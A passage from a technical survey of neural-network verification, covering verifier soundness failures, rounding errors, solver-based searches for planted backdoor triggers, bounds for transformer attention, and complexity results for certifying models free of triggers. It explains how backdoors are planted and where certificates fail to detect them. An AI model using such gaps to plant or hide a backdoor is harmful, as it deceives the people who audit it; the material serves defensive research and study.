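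Three verifiers gave false proofs. On a network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported all nine tasks as safe when they split on ReLUs. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which handled one type of layer incorrectly. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Matching results from two verifiers are therefore weaker evidence than they seem if the verifiers share code. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 19 of 20 tasks on two small transformers, and Zhou and colleagues could not find the cause.

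The test is also directly relevant to the search for hidden triggers, because it consists of rare bad inputs that gradient attacks had failed to find. The verifiers mostly failed to find them too. No tool found any of the 72 counterexamples planted in the transformers, the networks with two convolutional layers, and the networks with a tanh activation. The 100-second limit was usually too short, even for networks this small.

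Results were better in the 2025 competition, which used a similar benchmark with 50 planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 and NeuralSAT found 30. However, α,β-CROWN's team had proposed the benchmark, which may have helped. NeuralSAT wrongly declared 12 tasks safe and CORA wrongly declared 18 safe, and the main scoring gave both tools points for these answers.

A more reliable approach is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Some tools already do this, and the competition's organizers name it as a long-term goal for all entrants.

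### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Rounding can make a correct proof fail for the deployed network, partly because the order of operations affects the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Different processors and software libraries add the terms of a neural network's sums in different orders. In 2025, the competition's organizers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another.

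The 2026 rule is stricter about a counterexample's input, but the output may miss the bad range by up to 0.0001. A tool whose counterexample misses by that little still receives its points, but the organizers don't use the result to penalize another tool that reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since the result in borderline cases can still depend on the machine.

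When PyRAT runs on a CPU, it accounts for rounding in its own calculations so that its bounds remain valid. This does not account for rounding errors in the deployed network.

A proof is more robust to rounding errors if it leaves a margin between the proven bound and the limit. On the two safe parts of the three-ReLU square, the upper bound is 0 and the limit is 1, so ordinary rounding couldn't make the output bad. In general, the margin has to exceed the largest error the deployed network can accumulate, which depends on its number format, its hardware and the order of its additions.

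## Asking a solver whether a backdoor trigger exists

Most of the competition's image tasks involve checking whether a small change to one image can alter its label. A backdoor trigger has to work on many images, so ruling one out requires a different query. In the standard case, the trigger is a patch, such as a small white square in one corner, and the attacker trains the classifier to give a chosen target label to any image that contains it.

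Suppose we want to prove that no patch of a certain size forces the label 7 on most images. The solver gets the opposite claim. It treats the patch's pixels as unknowns and looks for values that do force the label, and if none exist, the network has no such trigger. Write $x[t]$ for the image $x$ with patch $t$ stamped on it, and $y$ for the target label. For a set $S$ of images and a required success rate $\theta$, the query is the universal-trigger question with a finite list of inputs:

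$$\exists\, t:\ \big|\{x\in S:\ f(x[t])=y\}\big|\ \ge\ \theta\,|S| .$$

Checking each image separately can suggest that a trigger exists when no single patch works on every image. Suppose the patch is one pixel with a value $t$ between 0 and 1. Image A gets the target label if $t\ge 0.7$, and image B gets it if $t\le 0.3$. Separate checks find a working value for each image, but no value works on both. For this reason, *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) argues that a shared perturbation needs a relational verifier, which reasons about several runs of the network together. An exact query needs one copy of the network per image, so a query over 100 images for a network with 250 ReLUs contains 25,000 ReLUs.

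The question is harder still if the trigger must work on every possible image. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that this version is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for ReLU networks, which puts it one level above NP-complete problems. Even checking a proposed patch then requires a hard search for an image on which it fails. With a finite list of images, checking a patch takes only one run per image, so most of the tools below work with a list or a sample.

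### VPN: solve on one image, test on the others

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that sends ordinary single-image queries to existing verifiers. The analyst supplies a set of correctly classified images, the side length of a square patch, and the number $k$ of images on which a trigger may fail. VPN then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks an image, a position for the patch and a target label.
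2. It asks the verifier for patch pixels that give this one image the target label.
3. If the verifier finds values, VPN stamps the same patch on the other images. If the patch fails on at most $k$ of them in total, VPN reports it as a trigger.
4. Otherwise, VPN adds a constraint that forbids exactly those values and asks again.
5. If no position and label yields a trigger for an image, VPN counts that image as impossible to poison. Once it has more than $k$ such images, it declares the network free of poisoning.

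The last step is the shortcut for ruling out universal triggers one input at a time.

Sun and colleagues trained four classifiers on handwritten digits, with a white square as the planted trigger and 7 as the target label. They ran VPN with the verifier Marabou on the two smaller classifiers to look for patches of 3 by 3 pixels. They then tried four of the resulting patches on all four classifiers.

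| Patch | Found on | 10 layers of 10 neurons | 10 layers of 20 neurons | Convolutional, 75,242 parameters | Convolutional, 746,138 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | first network | 95.7% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
| b | first network | 96.7% | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| c | first network | 96.7% | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| d | second network | 97.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 81.1% |

On the networks where VPN found them, the patches forced the label 7 on 94.7% to 96.7% of images. They also worked on 39.9% to 81.1% of images in the convolutional networks, which VPN had not analyzed. The planted white square worked on 98.9% to 99.9% of images. The patches VPN found did not always match the square's pixels or position.

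This transfer is the most useful idea in the paper. If a network is too large for a verifier, the analyst trains a small one on the same data, finds a trigger there and tries it on the large one. The trial only requires running the large network normally, so a success is conclusive however the trigger was found. A failure is much less informative. Sun and colleagues suggest that a proof for the small network might carry over to the large one under some condition on how well attacks transfer, but they do not derive that condition.

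They also tested traffic-sign classifiers with a Firefox logo as the planted trigger and "turn right" as the target. Marabou could not handle these networks, so they used another verifier, nnenum, which took 5,108 seconds to find a patch on a network with 139,515 parameters. The patch worked on just over 30% of images in that network and on 60% in a network with 494,251 parameters. The planted logo worked on all the images, so nnenum had found a much weaker trigger than the one in the training data.

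### Whether VPN can prove a network clean

Forbidding one set of pixel values makes almost no progress, because the values are continuous in the query and the verifier can return nearly the same patch again. In the two-image example, a search that starts from image A could return 0.7, then 0.701, then 0.7011, and never end. Adding image B's condition to the query would give the answer in one step. Restricting the pixels to 256 brightness levels makes the search finite, but a 3-by-3 patch still has about $4.7\times10^{21}$ possible values, and each failed attempt removes only one of them.

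VPN therefore needs a time limit. If a search times out, it returns "invalid", the same result as when the verifier has proved that no patch works. Enough timeouts can lead VPN to report that a backdoored network is free of poisoning. A sound version would return "unknown" in such cases.

The algorithm as printed also has a smaller flaw that makes timeouts unavoidable. Its list of target labels includes the image's own correct label, which the original pixels already produce. The query for that label always has solutions, usually infinitely many, so it can end only with an accepted trigger or a timeout. Keeping a separate count of images for each target label would fix this.

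The experiments with digits did not test this. Sun and colleagues used 16 images and set $k$ to 15, so a patch had to work on only one image, the one the verifier had solved for. VPN therefore stopped at the first solution and never had to reject a patch and try again. To declare a network clean, it would have had to rule out every patch on all 16 images. Checking just one image could take about 100 days, given 484 positions, ten labels and a limit of 1,800 seconds for each combination.

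Patches solved for one image also worked on about 95% of the others. This is still a real finding, but it reflects the networks as much as the solver. Sun and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained on clean data and found a patch that forced the label 2 on 57.3% of images in one small network and 68.2% in the other. As with text, a working universal trigger is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. The patches from the clean small networks did not transfer to clean convolutional ones, which might help distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones, but the paper reports too few examples to rely on.

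### Joint constraints and random samples

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) combines several images in one query. For each image, the tool fixes the pixels outside the patch and lets those inside it vary over their full range. It then uses DeepPoly to propagate linear bounds through the network, and adds a constraint that the target label must have the highest score. The patch pixels are the same unknowns for every image, so the tool can join the constraints and pass them to a solver.

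In the two-image example, the joint query contains both $t\ge 0.7$ and $t\le 0.3$, so the solver finds no solution. Since the bounds never exclude a real trigger, this proves that no patch at this position works on all the images. The tool repeats this check for every position. It often doesn't need the solver, because the target label's highest possible score on some image is below another label's lowest possible score.

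A solution, however, may exist only because the bounds are loose, so the tool first tries the solver's patch on the real network. If the patch fails, a numerical optimizer adjusts it to reduce a loss that measures how far the target label's score falls short on each image.

Such a query rules out only triggers that work on every image in the set, while real triggers sometimes fail. Pham and Sun deal with this by drawing many small random sets. If a trigger works on a share $\theta$ of images, it works on all $K$ images of a random set with probability $\theta^K$. For $\theta=0.9$ and $K=5$,

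$$0.9^5\approx 0.59 .$$

If a trigger works on 90% of images, then at least 59% (0.9^5) of random five-image sets have a trigger that works on all five, and the tool can prove at most about 41% of sets safe. If it proves clearly more than 41% safe, no trigger works on 90% of images.

A sequential hypothesis test determines when there is enough evidence. It keeps a running ratio that compares how well the results fit a share of safe sets just below 41% with how well they fit a share just above. With the paper's settings, each set the tool proves safe multiplies the ratio by 0.952, and every other set multiplies it by 1.034. The test accepts the network once the ratio falls to about 0.01, which takes at least 95 sets.

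On a network with three layers of ten neurons, the test needed exactly 95 sets for label 0, so the tool must have proved all of them safe. For label 2 it needed 188. Given the multipliers, 133 of those must have been safe, or 71%, still far above 41%. The chance of a wrong acceptance is about 1% per label, so over ten labels it could approach 10%.

Ruling out weaker triggers takes more work, because the tool has to prove a larger share of the sets safe. The table shows this for two ReLU networks.

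| Trigger success rate to rule out | Images per set | Share of sets that must be safe | Time, 3 layers of 10 neurons | Time, 5 layers of 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | over 41% | 32 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| 90% | 10 | over 65% | 47 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 80% | 5 | over 67% | 56 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 80% | 10 | over 89% | 69 minutes | 10 hours (time limit) |

These times are long for networks with 30 and 250 hidden neurons, even though the tool checked the ten labels in parallel. Pham and Sun ran the full test on only six networks. At the easiest setting, the tool cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. It reached the ten-hour limit at every setting on the largest network with tanh activations.

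### What the verified tasks and found triggers show

In the paper's main result, the tool verified 455 of 510 tasks, one for each combination of 51 networks and ten labels. The result covers larger networks, including one with three layers of 1,024 neurons, which took almost four hours. But these tasks used only the joint query, without the random sampling. To verify a task, the tool took the first 100 test images, dropped those that the network misclassified or that already had the target label, and proved that no 3-by-3 patch worked on all the rest.

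This is a weak property. A trigger that works on 95% of images would work on every image in a set of 80 less than 2% of the time, so the tool could correctly verify a network that has such a trigger. The six networks that went through the sampling test are better evidence about realistic backdoors.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks with a planted white square and recovered a trigger for 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average. Each recovered patch matched the planted one exactly. The search never began on the other 12 networks, because the planted trigger had failed on them.

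The test was easier than a real audit because Pham and Sun used the planted trigger to select the images before the search, keeping only those on which it worked. This guaranteed that a perfect trigger existed for the set. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't select images this way. The auditor could instead draw random sets of five, since a trigger that works on 90% of images would work on all five in 59% of the sets, but Pham and Sun did not try this in their experiment on poisoned networks. The success is also largely due to the optimizer. The paper describes its trigger generation as based on optimization and doesn't report how often the solver's own patch was enough.

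Like VPN, the tool found triggers in a network with no planted backdoor. On this small tanh network, its patches forced the labels 2 and 5 on at least 80% of images.

### Counting the images on which a trigger works

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool for measuring the effect of a known trigger. Given the trigger, its position and its target label, NPAQ estimates the share of all possible images with that trigger to which the network assigns the label.

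NPAQ works on binarized networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1 and whose neurons output one of two values. It translates the network into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the images being counted. Exact counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, so NPAQ estimates the count instead. It splits the solutions at random into groups of roughly equal size, uses a SAT solver to list the solutions in one group, and multiplies their number by the number of groups. At the settings Baluta and colleagues used, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability.

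NPAQ was applied to digit classifiers with up to 51,410 parameters, on images reduced to 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels. Fixing the trigger's pixels leaves $2^{96}$ possible images. Across all its applications, NPAQ finished 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each.

The counts differed greatly from the usual measurements on test images. In one network, the trigger worked on 77.70% of test images but only 0.19% of all possible images. In another, it worked on 11.96% of test images and 25.39% of all possible images. The two figures can diverge because almost all of the $2^{96}$ possible images are random noise. A network whose trigger fails on noise can still be dangerous to anyone who uses it on real digits, which is a good reason to define a backdoor over realistic images, even though the definition over all images is mathematically cleaner.

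These measurements may not have needed a solver. The smallest share in the results on triggers is 0.15%. Stamping the trigger on 10,000 random images and running the network on them would produce about 15 hits, enough to estimate the share with similar accuracy within seconds. Counting with a solver becomes worthwhile when the share is too small for sampling to produce any hits.

### Verifiers that allow a trigger to miss

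Pham and Sun's joint query requires a patch to work on every image in the set. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by counting failures inside the query. The attacker adds the same perturbation $\delta$ to every image and may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. For image $i$ and each wrong label $j$, bound propagation gives a linear lower bound $a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}$ on the correct label's lead. A mixed-integer solver then looks for the $\delta$ that leaves the fewest images with a guaranteed lead:

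$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\Big[\min_j\,(a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij})>0\Big].$$

The result is a guaranteed accuracy on these $n$ images, whatever shared perturbation the attacker chooses. The number of integer variables grows with the number of images and labels, but not with the size of the network, because bound propagation has already handled the ReLUs.

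Sharing the perturbation across images moderately improved the guarantees. On a small digit classifier, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 52.3% with separate checks to 63.3%. On the largest digit network, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% with both methods because the linear bounds were too loose. Zeng and colleagues also extend the guarantee from a sample to the whole population of images. From 1,000 images in one case, they conclude with 90% confidence that accuracy stays above 84.73% under any shared change of up to 6 brightness levels.

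This covers faint triggers spread over the whole image, but a white square changes a few pixels by the full range. Allowing changes that large at every pixel lets the attacker replace the entire image. Accordingly, Zeng and colleagues found no difference between the certificates of clean and backdoored networks at that strength. When they trained a network on the poisoned data with a defense against small perturbations, they could still identify the target label because its guaranteed accuracy was unusually high. This method uses the certificate as a signal to detect a backdoor and does not prove that no trigger exists.

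Later work tightens the bounds. Earlier relational verifiers computed their bounds only once and could not refine them, so Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) add branch and bound in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs, for instance on whether the value is higher in the first run or the second. They tested this on 817 problems about whether similar inputs always get similar outputs, not on triggers, and describe relational verification as still much underexplored.

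### The assumptions behind a "no backdoor" certificate

The methods differ in what the analyst has to fix in advance.

| | Trigger | Position | Target label | Images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | any square patch of a given size | tries all, same on every image | tries all | a fixed list |
| Pham and Sun | any rectangular patch of a given size | tries all, same on every image | tries each in turn | random test images, with a small chance of error |
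| Baluta and colleagues | one known pattern | given | given | every possible image |
| Zeng and colleagues | any small change to all pixels | whole image | any wrong label | a sample, with a statistical bound beyond it |

An analyst who is unsure of the trigger's size or shape can choose a square large enough to contain any plausible trigger, as Pham and Sun suggest, and the proof remains valid. But a larger square has more unknown pixels, which loosens the bounds and makes an inconclusive result more likely.

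The methods assume that the trigger has a fixed position, so they don't cover a sticker that appears in a different place in each photograph. They also assume that the trigger replaces or shifts pixels in the same way on every image. Pham and Sun think they could handle a trigger that the attacker blends into the image at a known strength, because blending is linear. They leave out triggers that depend on the image in more complicated ways, such as a reflection that looks natural in each scene.

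Some backdoors affect only one class of images, for example by making a face recognition system identify Bob as Alice when he wears the trigger. If Bob appears in 1% of the photographs, the trigger works on about 1% of them, so a correct certificate that no trigger works on at least 90% of images doesn't rule out this backdoor. Pham and Sun note that running the test on Bob's images alone would solve this. An analyst who doesn't suspect Bob has to check every pair of source and target labels, which means 90 pairs for a classifier of ten digits.

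Other triggers have no pixel pattern for a solver to find. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that certified robustness does not protect against semantic triggers, which are ordinary features of a scene, or against physical objects in front of the camera. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) adds triggers that combine several signals, and says that formal verification cannot scale to large models with many branches. None of the experiments above used triggers made of tokens.

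A defender who still has a trusted copy of the network needs to assume little about what the trigger looks like. In *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021), the defender uploads a network to a cloud service and wants to know whether someone has altered its weights. The SMT solver Z3 searches for an input on which a typical alteration would noticeably change the output, and the defender sends that input to the service. Z3 found such an input in 71 seconds for a network with 60 hidden neurons that distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs. On that input, the output of a tampered copy differed by 7.4 percentage points.

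To reach larger networks, Docena and colleagues first fixed each ReLU in its most common state on the training data, then released the least predictable ones one at a time until Z3 found a solution. This worked with up to 120 hidden neurons but failed at 180. A matching output doesn't prove that the service's copy is intact, because the query covers only one typical alteration. The method also can't detect a backdoor that came from the training data, because the defender's own copy would contain it too.

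Rounding errors can invalidate these certificates, as they can other proofs about networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes how an attacker could build a backdoor that activates only if the top-left pixel exceeds some value and the computer uses 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could solve for that pixel and still miss the backdoor. The backdoors actually built for the paper are easy to spot by inspection, though, because they need very large weights.

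## Extending verification to transformers and token inputs

The backdoor searches in image classifiers solve for pixel values, which a solver can change by any amount. A verifier for language models needs valid bounds on attention and a region of inputs that corresponds to text. Researchers have improved the bounds steadily since 2020 but have made much less progress on defining the region.

### Why bounds loosen in a transformer

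Between its ReLUs, a ReLU network multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights, which linear bounds handle exactly. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, enclose each such product between two planes. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then

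$$l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y\ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y .$$

The left side holds because $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ can't be negative, and the right side because $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$ can't be.

Suppose $x$ and $y$ both equal the same input $t$, which lies between −1 and 1. The product is $t^2$, so it is never below 0. The lower plane $-x-y-1$ drops to −3 at $t=1$, and a second valid plane, $x+y-1$, drops to −3 at $t=-1$. Their average is −1 everywhere, which is much better but still too low. No plane that holds for every pair $(x,y)$ in the square can do better, because it must be at most −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the product is −1, and therefore also at their midpoint, where $t=0$. Splitting the range at $t=0$ gives each half a plane with the correct minimum of 0. But a transformer computes a very large number of such products, and a verifier can't split on all of them.

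Softmax then couples all the positions, since raising one score lowers every other weight. Suppose three positions contribute −2, 1 and 3 to a safety margin, and each exponentiated score lies between 1 and 3. Each weight, taken separately, lies between 1/7 and 3/5, which gives a lower bound of −0.63 on the weighted average. The weights that produce this bound are impossible because they add up to only 0.89. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises the bound to −0.51. The true minimum over these score ranges is −0.40, which occurs when the first score is at its highest and the other two are at their lowest.

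Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the bounds only place the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, the result can vary tenfold even when the numerator is fixed. Shi and colleagues removed the division from their models, which kept similar accuracy. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the division and uses the fact that the squares of the $d$ normalized numbers add up to about $d$, so none can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in size. For the smallest GPT-2 model, where $d=768$, that limit is about 28 before the layer's learned scaling. The limit stops the bounds from growing indefinitely, but it holds for every input, so it can't by itself show that one region is safer than another.

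Errors also compound with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's loose ranges. When Shi and colleagues used plain interval bounds, the input change they could certify shrank by a factor of roughly 300 to 1,400 with each added layer.

### Certified results on small transformers

Shi and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers with one to three layers. Judging by the layer sizes, the largest has about 1.6 million weights, not counting the word vectors. They looked for the largest distance that one word's vector can move in any direction while the label provably stays the same. They also tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changes the label. The table gives the average straight-line distances over ten sentences from each of two review datasets.

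| Layers | Yelp: certified distance | Yelp: nearest word that changes the label | SST: certified distance | SST: nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

On Yelp, the certified distance falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. Loose bounds explain part of this gap. The rest may be real, because a vector between words can change the label even if no word at that distance does. Shi and colleagues left out pretrained models such as BERT because methods at the time could not bound them tightly.

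Bonaert and colleagues followed in 2021 with DeepT, which writes each uncertain value as a center plus multiples of shared unknowns, so it can track which values move together. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) credits DeepT's better speed and precision to techniques such as reducing the number of unknowns and requiring the softmax weights to add up to 1. The same paper pursues exact verification, but only for small transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function.

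Work from 2026 goes back to the planes around a product. Shi and colleagues always used the same pair. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, blend it with the opposite pair:

$$(1-\alpha)\,(\text{first plane})+\alpha\,(\text{second plane}),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

Every blend is valid, so their tool adjusts $\alpha$ for each product, much as α,β-CROWN does for each ReLU, until the safety margin becomes positive. In the example with $t^2$, $\alpha=1/2$ raises the bound from −3 to −1. They tested ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers, and six-layer models with about 9 million weights in their layers. As before, only one word's vector could change, and the models had no division in their normalization layers. The certified distance was up to 3.6 times that of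 Shi and colleagues' method on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT, with little or no gain on one-layer models.

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also interpolates between known planes. It offers an alternative that first bounds the product by quadratic functions and then takes tangents to them. Both versions verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and their advantage in tightness grew with depth. That two groups arrived at nearly the same improvement makes it more credible that the fixed choice of plane was a real weakness.

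Others worked on softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter curved bounds and verified more images on three small attention networks than the usual linear bounds did. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the minimum exactly once the range of each score is known. With $c_j$ for the contribution of position $j$, sorted from lowest to highest, and $L_j$ and $U_j$ for the limits on its exponentiated score, the minimum is the smallest of

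$$\tau_m=\frac{\sum_{j\le m}c_jU_j+\sum_{j>m}c_jL_j}{\sum_{j\le m}U_j+\sum_{j>m}L_j},\qquad m=0,\dots,K .$$

Each candidate gives the $m$ lowest contributions their highest scores and the others their lowest. In the example with three positions, the four candidates have values 0.67, −0.40, 0 and 0.67, so the minimum is −0.40. For $K$ positions, only $K+1$ candidates need to be checked, although the box of scores has $2^K$ corners.

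Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested this on image classifiers with a single attention layer or block, in which image patches serve as tokens. Every pixel could change by the stated share of the brightness range.

| Model | Pixel change | Certified, standard linear bounds | Certified with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
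| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Clothing, full block | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Clothing, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The digit rows include only images the model classified correctly, while the clothing rows include all images, of which the model classified 70.8% correctly. On some small attention blocks, the method also certified more cases than branch and bound did with ten minutes per case (62.5% against 50.0% in one setting), and took less than a tenth of a second.

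Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no method can improve on this bound using only the contributions and a separate range for each score. A tighter bound has to track how the scores move together. In the example, if one word change raises all three scores by the same amount, the weights stay at 1/3 and the margin stays at 0.67, but the exact bound on the box is still −0.40. Longer inputs are also harder to certify. In their synthetic tests, the certified share fell from 18% with four positions to 0% with 32 or more, and ordinary prompts have hundreds or thousands of tokens.

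### Word vectors and actual words

The text results above cover a ball around one word's vector, but a user can only enter words. The vocabulary is a finite set of points, and a small ball around one of them may contain no other. The certificate then covers no word a user could enter except the original. Counterexamples can also be vectors that no text produces, as in the competition's text benchmark.

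The ball isn't needed to check replacements of a single word. Shi and colleagues had to run the model on every word in the vocabulary to fill in the comparison columns of their table, and those runs already show which replacements change the label. A verifier would be more useful when several words change at once. When Shi and colleagues let two words vary, using shorter sentences, the certified distances were about half as large as for one word.

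A planted trigger usually lies outside such a region altogether. "Quartz ledger:" adds four tokens to a prompt, and no ball around the words of the original prompt contains the longer one. To cover it, a verifier would have to reserve four positions and let each hold any vector from the vocabulary. An exact encoding gives each position a yes-or-no unknown $a_v$ for every vocabulary entry $v$, with word vector $E_v$:

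$$x=\sum_{v}a_vE_v,\qquad \sum_v a_v=1,\qquad a_v\in\{0,1\}.$$

With the 49,152 vocabulary entries in Khilar's model, four positions need 196,608 of these unknowns before the solver encodes any layers. If the solver drops the whole-number requirement, each position can hold a blend of all the vocabulary entries. The queries and keys then range far more widely than in any experiment above, and current bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything.

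So none of these certificates rules out even a one-token trigger, which enumeration can do for one prompt in seconds.

### Synonyms, deletions and masks

To certify a model against synonym substitution, the analyst lists the permitted replacements for each word, and the verifier computes the smallest box containing their vectors. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced certified training against word substitutions in 2019, using interval bounds on recurrent and convolutional networks. If each word in a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced by one of eight synonyms, one pass of bound propagation can cover all $1.2\times10^{19}$ versions. The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word, so false alarms are possible.

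*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) applies this kind of certification to decoder-only transformers, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, as in today's language models. The analyst describes the permitted edits as a small program. The method rewrites the attention layer as a recurrent network that reads the text from left to right. This makes the bounds more precise, but the equivalence is for a single layer.

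These methods certify the model itself for the listed edits. This helps against an attacker who rewords a review to change its label. It provides little evidence about a backdoor, because a trigger such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" isn't a synonym of anything in the prompt, and an analyst would have to know the trigger already to add it to the list of permitted insertions.

Deletion methods can handle unknown insertions, but they certify a procedure built around the model. In erase-and-check (Kumar et al., 2024), a safety filter examines the prompt and shortened copies of it, and the procedure rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, removing 0 to 20 tokens from the end produces 21 versions, one of which is the original request. The procedure therefore rejects the prompt whenever the filter recognizes the original as harmful.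 If up to three inserted tokens can be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, there are 166,751 versions to check.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore class this as a certificate for a wrapper, not for the transformer's own computation. It also protects only against triggers that disguise a harmful request. If someone puts "Quartz ledger:" before a harmless question about Peru, deleting the phrase leaves a harmless question, so there is nothing for the filter to flag and the model still gives the wrong answer.

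Masking methods classify many copies of a text with most words hidden and take a majority vote. Suppose each copy shows five randomly chosen words out of 100, and an attacker has replaced three words. A copy contains at least one of the replaced words with probability

$$1-\binom{97}{5}\Big/\binom{100}{5}\approx 14.4\% .$$

Replacing three words can therefore move at most 14.4 percentage points of the vote from the winning label to another. If the winner leads by more than 28.8 points, no three-word trigger can change the vote, provided that it replaces words and doesn't add any. In practice the vote comes from a sample of copies, so the guarantee is statistical. It also applies only to the vote. The underlying model can still have a backdoor that works whenever someone runs it on the full text. Few tasks beyond simple classification are possible with only five words out of 100 visible.

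### How hard the question is in general

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether any algorithm could decide, for every transformer, if some input produces a given output. They show that the answer depends mainly on input length and numerical precision. With exact arithmetic and no limit on input length, the problem is undecidable. To prove this, they build a transformer that accepts a text only if it describes a valid solution to a tiling puzzle, and no algorithm can decide whether such puzzles have solutions. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

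The problem becomes decidable if either the length or the precision has a fixed limit. With a limit on length, it is NP-complete when running time is measured against the number of tokens. With a fixed number of bits per value and no limit on length, it is NEXPTIME-hard, so running time can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer even for an algorithm that guesses correctly at every step. The hardness proofs use hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions. The softmax case was left open.

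*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when text length is unlimited, it is undecidable whether a transformer accepts at least one text. This holds even for transformers with only two softmax layers and no information about the order of the tokens. Such a transformer can count how often each token occurs and check whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. It accepts at least one text only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation.

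*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies models in which each position attends to exactly one other position. Attention can be restricted to earlier positions, as in a language model. The verification problem for these models is EXPSPACE-complete even at fixed precision. The length of the shortest input that a model accepts can be doubly exponential in the model's size, so even a small transformer can have a trigger too long to write down.

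Deployed models have a maximum prompt length, so the NP-complete case applies to them. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, analyze this case for a model that might reveal a secret. With greedy decoding, deciding whether some prompt leaks the secret is NP-complete, and certifying that none does is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, some safe models have no short proof of safety. As with ReLU networks, these results describe the worst case.

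Feng and Stiller also identify an easy case. If a model has one attention layer with one head, a fixed query and no further processing, its output is a fraction

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i b_i},\qquad b_i>0,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend only on the token at position $i$. The fraction exceeds a threshold $\tau$ exactly when $\sum_i(a_i-\tau b_i)>0$, so the best token for each position can be chosen separately. For three free tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that means comparing 150,000 values instead of 125 trillion combinations. The search is exact and uses real tokens throughout.

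The method still works if earlier layers look only at short stretches of neighboring tokens. But with a second head, the output is a sum of two fractions and the best token at one position depends on the others, which makes certification co-NP-complete again. Certification is also co-NP-complete with two full attention layers of one head each, even if the model's decisions are never extremely close. Real language models have dozens of layers with many heads, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

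### The size gap

Liu and colleagues tested the largest models in the robustness experiments above, six-layer classifiers with about 9 million weights in their layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how to carry bounds through pretrained transformers at the scale of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Its certificates concern whether an explanation of the model's inner workings holds throughout a small neighborhood of an input, and they do not establish that the model has no triggers.

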